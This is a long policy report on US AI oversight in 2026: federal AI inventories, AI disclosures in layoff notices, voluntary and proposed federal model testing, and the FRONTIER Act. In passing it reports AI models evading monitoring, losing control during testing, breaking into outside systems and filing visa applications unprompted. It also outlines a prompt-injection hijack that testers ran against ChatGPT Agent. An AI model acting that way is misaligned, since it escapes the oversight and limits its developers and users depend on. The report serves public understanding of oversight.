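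Secrecy is easier to justify for frontier model incidents than for car crashes. NHTSA publishes crash details partly because police reports already make much of the information public. People outside a lab may not know that a model evaded its monitoring, and a detailed account of how a thief reached the weights could help the next thief. Companies may also be franker if plaintiffs' lawyers can't read their reports. But when outsiders know less, they depend more on the state to act on the reports it receives. California's yearly summary will help only a little, because the law covers perhaps a dozen companies and Cal OES may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

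One compromise is the aviation system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, which lets pilots and other workers report mistakes confidentially. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Pilots who promptly report unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. The system works partly because there are thousands of pilots, so a report without a name is hard to trace.

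Several voluntary databases already collect AI incidents. The nonprofit AI Incident Database has accepted public submissions since 2020 and holds more than a thousand cases, mostly from news reports. The OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in the news. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, lets companies share security incidents with one another anonymously. The first two are useful for studying harms that reach the public, such as chatbots that give dangerous advice or deepfake fraud. They could include the Hugging Face attack because it made the news, but they could not include the losses of control during OpenAI's testing until California's attorney general described them in his lawsuit.

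## Federal AI inventories and layoff notices

Two kinds of reporting requirements apply to organizations that use AI, whether or not they build it. Federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, and employers in New York and Connecticut that announce mass layoffs must say whether technology played a part.

### How the agency inventory began

Trump created the inventory by signing Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, a month after losing the presidential election. The order required agencies to list their AI uses every year, share the lists with one another and publish them. It left out defense and national security systems, sensitive uses, research, and AI built into ordinary products such as word processors.

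Congress made the inventory a statutory requirement two years later. Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, had proposed the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* in 2021, and congressional leaders added it to the defense bill for fiscal year 2023. The House passed that bill 350–80 and the Senate 83–11, but neither chamber voted on the inventory separately. Biden signed it on December 23, 2022.

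The act directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to make each agency keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses. According to the text Syfert reproduces, OMB had to start within 60 days of enactment and continue "for a period of 5 years". The duty expires on December 23, 2027, if the five years run from enactment, or on February 21, 2028, if they run from the end of the 60 days.

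### What Biden and Trump changed

OMB expanded the inventory in March 2024 with memo M-24-10, which carried out part of Biden's Executive Order 14110. Agencies had to mark uses that could affect people's safety or rights, such as some medical devices and face recognition tools. They also had to apply minimum safeguards to those uses, including testing and monitoring, or stop them unless a senior official granted a waiver. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* describes the resulting list as a significant expansion of the 2023 list.

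Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memo that April with M-25-21. The new memo kept the yearly inventory and the idea of minimum safeguards, but it merged the two sensitive categories into one, "high-impact" AI. FedScoop, a government technology news site, found that the new memo's examples of high-impact AI left out election integrity tools and tools that copy a person's voice or likeness without consent. About 16 percent of the AI uses agencies reported in 2024 were in the old categories.

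The process also became less open. OMB published its instructions to agencies in earlier years, but FedScoop had to obtain the 2025 version itself. Agencies then missed deadlines around the government shutdown that fall. OMB published the combined list on April 14, 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

### What the inventory contains

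Each entry names the agency and the AI use, describes the use's purpose and output, and gives its stage, from planning to retirement. For high-impact uses, agencies also answer questions about testing, monitoring and whether people can appeal a decision. A veteran might learn from the list that a hospital system uses software to flag patients at risk of suicide and that clinicians review the results, but the entry would not normally include the software's error rate.

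OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies leave some AI uses off the individual list if they certify each year that those uses exist. Agencies must still list every high-impact use individually. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this certification.

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Some 2024 counts that include late filings total about 2,100, which would make the increase about 70 percent instead of 105 percent. About half of the 2025 entries describe tools that agencies have deployed or are piloting.

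NASA's figures show why the totals are hard to interpret. FedScoop reported that NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, an increase of roughly 2,260 percent, which implies about 18 the year before. An earlier NASA inventory had listed 390. NASA probably changed what it counted, especially in research, since it almost certainly did not abandon nearly all of its AI and then bring it back.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found similar problems in December 2023. It reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which had together reported about 1,200 AI uses. Some entries didn't give the stage of development, and two inventories included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations, including that 15 agencies add missing information or correct their data.

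Despite these gaps, researchers have used the lists. GAO compared entries from 11 agencies and found that their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Brookings, a research institution, calculated that 54 percent of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement. Outsiders could not have made these calculations across so many agencies from any other public source.

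### Why the inventory has lasted

The inventory has survived two changes of party in the White House, and NHTSA's crash order has survived one. The inventory had an advantage because, unlike the crash order, it doesn't require private companies to file anything. Agency staff compile it, and they can't easily lobby against an instruction from the president's own budget office. Companies that sell AI to the government may even benefit, since they can learn from the lists what agencies want.

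The inventory requirement was also easier to keep because both administrations had a use for it. Biden's officials used the inventory to identify tools that needed safeguards. Trump's memo is titled "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust", and a growing inventory is evidence that agencies are adopting the technology.

Enforcement is the weak point. An agency that files a poor inventory faces criticism from GAO but no fine. Each agency also decides which of its uses are high-impact, and that label brings extra work, so officials have a reason to apply it sparingly. FedScoop found that agencies differed substantially in how many such uses they disclosed. Some of the variation reflects differences in the agencies' work, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

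If Congress lets the statutory duty expire, the inventory will depend on Trump's 2020 order and the 2025 memo. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) already cites the memo as one of its legal bases, so agencies would still have an instruction to follow. But a later president could withdraw the order and the memo without asking Congress.

### New York's checkbox

Since 1989, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act has generally required employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Several states have stricter versions. Adding a question about AI to these notices adds little work because employers already have to file them.

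Governor Hochul announced a question about automation for New York's layoff notices in her January 2025 State of the State address, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. The state's Labor Department added it to the notice form that year without a new statute. Employers check a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and then name the technology.

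In the first year, no employer reported AI as a reason, according to National Law Review. Nationally, companies have been much more willing to cite it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. In that count, employers attributed 142,393 American job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total.

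The two figures cover different places and months, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. Companies may exaggerate AI's role to investors, since automation sounds better than falling sales. They may also avoid admitting it on a government form that reporters and unions can read. The form's question is also vague, because a company that cuts staff to pay for AI investments could honestly say that automation did not replace anyone. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

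### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut put a similar question into a statute. Its Senate passed broader AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, objected. Legislators passed a more targeted package, SB 5, on May 1, 2026, and Lamont signed it later that month. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state acted despite Trump's order against state AI laws. Democrats control both chambers, so the bill didn't need Republican votes.

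Since October 1, 2026, employers that file a federal layoff notice with the state's Labor Department must disclose whether the cuts "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", as quoted by Ogletree Deakins. Employers must answer either way, which may work better than a box that looks optional. There does not appear to be a public count of the answers yet.

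The layoff clause is a small part of the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists rules on companion chatbots, automated hiring tools and labels for AI-generated content, and plans for a regulatory sandbox where companies could test products under relaxed rules. The CHRO Association, which represents senior personnel executives, complained that the law adds to an "increasingly inconsistent" patchwork of state rules.

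SB 5 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California, New York and Illinois. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets about the same level of harm as SB 53 and requires a link to autonomous cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Faegre Drinker, 2026). This leaves out some of the dangers that worry AI researchers, such as a model that escapes its developer's control without attacking anything.

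Connecticut requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 1, 2027. California already requires one, so most of these companies should have little to add. Connecticut's maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. Connecticut adopted California's employee protections, but published accounts of the law don't mention a duty to publish safety frameworks.

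### California cuts a worker protection bill down to a notice

California went further than a yes-or-no question, but not as far as unions wanted. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, a bill by Democratic state Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the original bill would have required 90 days' notice when technology displaced workers, let those workers bid first on other jobs with the employer, and made companies that gave no notice liable for back pay. Legislators removed these provisions from later versions, which would still have made companies report when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI.

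The final law keeps only the addition to existing layoff notices. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a layoff, the employer must say how many jobs it is replacing, what those workers did, and what kind of system will do the work. The state must publish summaries of the notices every quarter. Legislators replaced the rule on hiring freezes with a study due by January 1, 2028.

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The California Farm Bureau's *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) also records its opposition. In the three Senate committees whose votes the California Legislature listed by name, only Democrats voted yes and only Republicans voted no. The Assembly passed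 the final version 56–15 and the Senate 29–10, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

| | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | At least 50 full-time workers in the state | At least 100 workers | At least 75 workers at the site |
| Smallest mass layoff covered | 25 workers if they are a third of the site, otherwise 250 | 50 workers if they are a third of the site, otherwise 500 | 50 workers in 30 days |
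| What the employer discloses | Whether technology contributed, and which technology | Whether the cuts are related to AI or other technological change | Jobs replaced, tasks automated and type of system |
| Start | 2025 | October 1, 2026 | 2027 |

Giella gives July 2027 as the start of California's rule, but the statute sets no special date, and California laws normally take effect on January 1. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the older notice thresholds and penalties unchanged. It is unclear whether an employer that files on time but omits the AI details would owe the existing penalty of up to $500 a day.

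The thresholds matter as much as the wording. If an insurer with 300 workers at one office replaces 60 claims clerks with software, it must file a notice in California. It would not have to in New York or Connecticut, because 60 is only a fifth of the office. If it instead stops replacing clerks who leave, none of the three laws requires a notice.

### Bills that would require regular reports

New York legislators tried to close this gap with S.8706, the AI Labor Information Act, sponsored by Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, both Democrats. The bill would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on workers displaced, hours cut, jobs created and positions left unfilled because of AI, according to the New York State Senate. The Labor Department would publish the combined results.

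The bill passed the Senate 38–22 and the Assembly 105–35 in June 2026 (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Senator George Borrello, one of two Republicans who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, voted against it. He objected to the fine of $500 a day and asked how a company could know whether AI had affected its hiring. He said it was unclear whether a business owner's using ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of paying a marketer would count. He suggested that the Labor Department survey employers instead.

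Borrello has a point about measurement, since companies may answer a confidential survey more frankly than a form with their name on it, and the Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI and staffing. But a survey depends on who chooses to respond, and it can't show what a particular employer is doing. The bill would publish only totals, so the public couldn't use it to check on a particular employer either.

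Hochul had not signed the bill by September 4, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), and there is no sign that she has acted on it since. The CHRO Association called the bill the most expansive plan of its kind in the country and noted that Hochul had vetoed other substantial AI bills under business pressure.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act on November 5, 2025. The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining linked to AI to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results. The requirement could later extend to some private companies, according to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025).

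Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) describes the bill as a sign that both parties worry about jobs even as the Trump administration promotes AI. Senators can support it without having a view on whether a model could help build a weapon. Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, introduced a House version in June 2026 with James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, who can vote in committee but not on final passage.

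Hawley and Warner's bill does not appear to have moved since the Senate sent it to HELP, the labor committee that also holds Grassley's whistleblower bill. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act also has a clause on AI in layoff notices, but whether that clause survives depends on a much larger bargain over state AI laws.

The jobs bills have a harder path than the laws on frontier models in one respect. SB 53's main duties apply to perhaps a dozen companies, while Hawley and Warner's bill would cover thousands of employers in every industry and congressional district. Few of those employers would gain anything from telling the government that they replaced people with software.

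## Federal testing of AI models

Employers and agencies can report only what they already know about the AI they use. Federal testers examine a model directly, so they may find abilities or flaws that its developer missed. But no federal law gives them a general right to see a company's unreleased model, so they depend on the company's cooperation.

### The AI Safety Institute

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety promises at the Biden White House. Their promises included letting people inside and outside the company test their models before release, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Three months later, Biden's executive order on AI told developers of the largest models to report their test results. The Commerce Department then announced the AI Safety Institute, which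 would run its own tests, and put it inside NIST, which has almost no power to compel companies.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The public announcement set no minimum testing period and didn't commit anyone to publish results.

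The institute and its British counterpart first used this access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They tested each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development. As part of the o1 test, the American testers gave the model 40 public hacking exercises, each of which required it to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately weak system or cracking a code. It solved 18 of the 40, and the best comparison model solved 14.

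The institutes published long reports on both models, warning that they had limited time for testing and that the models might show more ability with better tools. The Claude report came out about four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report about two weeks after.

### A new name under Trump

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked Biden's order. The institute had no statutory protection because a bill to establish it in law cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but never reached a floor vote.

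Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new instructions were to focus on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the security of foreign models, and to help resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It still gained access to models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers.

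The tests could still find serious problems. In 2025 CAISI staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants instructions where the model will read them, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, before it and CAISI described the episode publicly that September.

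CAISI published much more about the Chinese developer DeepSeek that same month. Its evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, since anyone can download the models. An American company that keeps its weights private has more say over what testers see and what they can publish.

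### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

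The order concerns models that are very good at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had 60 days to create classified tests of this ability. The NSA's director uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials also had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for sharing models, which works in this order:

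1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then gives the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it chooses together with the government. They can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

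According to law firm summaries, including Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, so officials could see it well over a month before the public does. News reports often described the period as a month before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be taking part.

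A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The signed version also gave the commerce secretary a consulting role that was not in the draft.

The order disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing or preclearance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A developer that declines to share a model faces no penalty and can release it on schedule.

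Unlike a compute threshold, the order's test lets the NSA designate a small model if the model is good enough at hacking, which would meet Newsom's objection to the size threshold in SB 1047. However, a company can count its own computing operations but cannot run the classified test itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers may learn little about how officials evaluate their models, because officials share results only "as appropriate". The order also sets no deadline for officials to respond and gives developers little opportunity to dispute a designation.

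The public may learn less from federal testing under the 2026 order than under the 2024 agreements. The agreements led to reports that anyone could download, but the order's assessments are classified, and its provisions for sharing them concern developers and researchers.

### The September accord

By September 2026, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and AI executives were warning of worse incidents. Trump responded on social media that the danger was a "hoax" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

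On September 29, after he and Johnson had lunch with AI executives at the White House, Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

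Trump later called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legally binding rules. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the six signatories, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Neither company seems to have faced any official consequences.

A signatory that broke its promise might face some legal risk, because the FTC could treat a false public claim about safety as deceiving consumers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that follows up on the accord. But the commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is harder for a promise about board meetings than for one about a product.

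### Cruz's objection

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made testing compulsory. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

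Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected. Senators often make such requests knowing that someone will object, because doing so puts the opponent on record. The failed request is not evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill, which did not yet have a number and had not been through a committee.

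Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States competed with China. His objection to the board's power is reasonable, since a board that writes enforceable standards does more than gather information, but it doesn't explain why Congress could not pass the 45-day access rule by itself.

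The length of access was not the main obstacle either, since the administration's own May draft had allowed for up to 90 days, twice Warner's minimum. But that draft was for a voluntary program, and Warner wanted a legal duty.

Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The talks had stalled by then, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

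### The SI Force's deadlines

Trump also signed an order on September 29 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House's AI task force is therefore called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Ferguson and Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary.

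According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

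The SI Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". But the meeting did not cover any new rules, and a developer that told the SI Force nothing would not break any law.

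On December 3 the six signatories agreed to dates for what they had promised in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
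| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The auditors should start work a year before Illinois requires any. But the White House list, unlike the Illinois law, doesn't commit companies to publishing auditors' findings. It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor had examined a model.

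Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". The most likely penalty for missing a deadline is public embarrassment, or trouble with an administration that also buys AI and decides export licenses. That may be enough to get six companies whose executives signed alongside the president to comply. But these penalties depend on the White House wanting to enforce the accord, and officials who publicly celebrated it might be slow to announce that a signatory had broken it.

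### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing a year before Warner did. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. The department has experience handling dangerous secrets because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

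The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. A developer would have to take part in the testing and hand over what the department asked for, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. It could not release the model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly require a good test result for release.

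Even so, the bill would require much more than a transparency law does. It would also make the department send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could include nationalizing work on superintelligence. This probably scared off some lawmakers who would have accepted testing alone.

By 2026 the government was already testing AI models, which gave Hawley another Republican argument to answer. He welcomed the testing but told reporters, "I'd like to put a little more process around it". On the day of the accord, he repeated in the Washington Post his call for mandatory testing. His bill had not reached the Senate floor by then, and there is no sign that it has since.

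### Reporting by defense contractors

Congress can also impose duties on companies as a condition of selling to the government. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed such conditions for companies selling to the Pentagon in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) describes the bill's terms in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

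The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted action. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

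Contractors would also have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior by a model. Unlike California, the Pentagon would therefore hear about a theft even if nobody was hurt.

The reports would go to the Pentagon, not the public. A company could avoid them by giving up large defense contracts, but few would want to. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, was not among the eight. A rule based on contracts could therefore miss a leading developer because of an unrelated dispute.

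Banks presents the bill as protection against spies, and Gillibrand presents it as a guardrail on military AI, so neither senator has to persuade colleagues that AI might escape human control. The bill was still a proposal in early December.

| Measure | What outsiders get | Legal force | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 testing agreements | Access to major new models before and after release | Voluntary | No penalty |
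| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days with models that hack well | Binds agencies, voluntary for developers | No penalty |
| September accord and December deadlines | An auditor hired by each company | Nonbinding promise | No direct legal penalty, possible political pressure |
| Warner's bill | At least 45 days with new models | None, blocked | Would have broken federal law |
| Risk Evaluation Act | What the Energy Department needs for testing | None, not enacted | No lawful release, and at least $1 million a day |
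| Defense contractor bill | Security details and incident reports | None, not enacted | Could not keep large AI contracts |

### What voluntary testing gains and loses

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it let the government find flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it would not have found if it had waited for a mandate. The AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements about ten months after the Commerce Department announced the institute, and published its first joint test within another three months. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require testing, has been in the Senate for longer than that.

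Cooperation also improves the tests. Engineers who want a tester to succeed can explain how a system works, supply a version without its usual safeguards, and fix a problem the next day. A law can make a company hand over a model, but making its staff helpful is harder. Companies have their own reasons to take part, because the government has knowledge they lack. For example, a developer cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, since most of its staff aren't allowed to know them.

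Developers can stop cooperating with voluntary testing when it becomes inconvenient. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves if it hurt their share price. A developer whose rival is about to release a better model has a strong reason to cut a 30-day test to five days, and the public might never find out. Voluntary testing also doesn't cover companies that never agreed to it.

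Mandatory tests can be secret, though supporters of a mandate sometimes assume the results would be public. Which agency is in charge may matter as much as whether testing is mandatory. Representative Lori Trahan argued for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". The June order gave the NSA the main role in deciding which models to cover.

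Even the Commerce Department's testers may be losing their political independence. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said in November 2026 that officials at the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants both safe models and fast releases could pressure testers to finish quickly or soften a finding. A mandate would not prevent this unless Congress also protected the center's staff and budget. A House draft from June would have given the center a statutory basis and $100 million a year, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

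Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers. But the government could safely publish the date and length of each test and whether the developer changed the model afterward. Outsiders could then see which companies had stopped taking part.

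## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

When Senator Cruz blocked Warner's testing bill in September 2026, one of his complaints was that it did nothing about the patchwork of state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already proposed a bill that would create federal disclosure duties for AI developers and, in exchange, stop states from regulating how companies develop models.

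### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft, a version circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as the latest of a growing number of frameworks in Congress. Most of its pages covered subjects with little connection to frontier models, including scholarships, fraud penalties, layoff notices and data center cooling. The sponsors had folded in several existing bipartisan bills, including one to give CAISI a statutory basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This is a common way to build support, since each smaller bill brings its own backers.

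The disclosure duties were largely the same as California's, including the revenue threshold and incident deadlines, but the incident reports would have gone to CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, new provisions would have allowed fines of up to $1 million a day and required every large developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISI. The IVO would have checked whether the developer followed its framework and also whether the framework was good enough, which no state requires.

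In return, for three years the draft would have overridden any state or local law specifically targeting the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI and applied their general laws to AI companies. DLA Piper concluded that the clause could cover all three state frontier laws.

This was a poor trade for a state that already had a disclosure law. People in Ohio can read a framework that a company posts online to comply with California's law, so the federal duties would have produced few new public documents. Most of the gain would have come from the verification and the federal fines. In return, states would have given up the power to pass stronger laws for three years, while the technology was changing quickly.

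Several groups that wanted regulation therefore opposed the draft. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the draft takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". ARI ran advertisements against the override in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed the override. The Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. One of them, Ted Lieu, had led an earlier bipartisan task force on AI with Obernolte.

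Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which still called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. In Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), Trahan said she would not have started the work unless she believed "something needs to happen this year".

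### What the July bill required

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Two more Republicans, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, cosponsored it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress.

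The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially changed model, and incident reports |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fees, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
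| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The large tier improves on the state laws, which use only a revenue threshold. A company with $100 million in yearly sales that spends billions on training is not a large developer in California, but it would be under this bill. A laboratory with no sales would still escape the main duties, however much it spent, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions.

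The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require yearly audits starting a year after enactment. The audit provision closely follows the Illinois law, down to the wording on substantial compliance. The bill also addresses one weakness of the Illinois law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit simply by promising very little.

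The bill's incident rules would require more reporting than any state's do. A developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold, would probably have counted as a loss of control under the bill. Anthropic's four intrusions are harder to classify because the bill does not define "loss of control".

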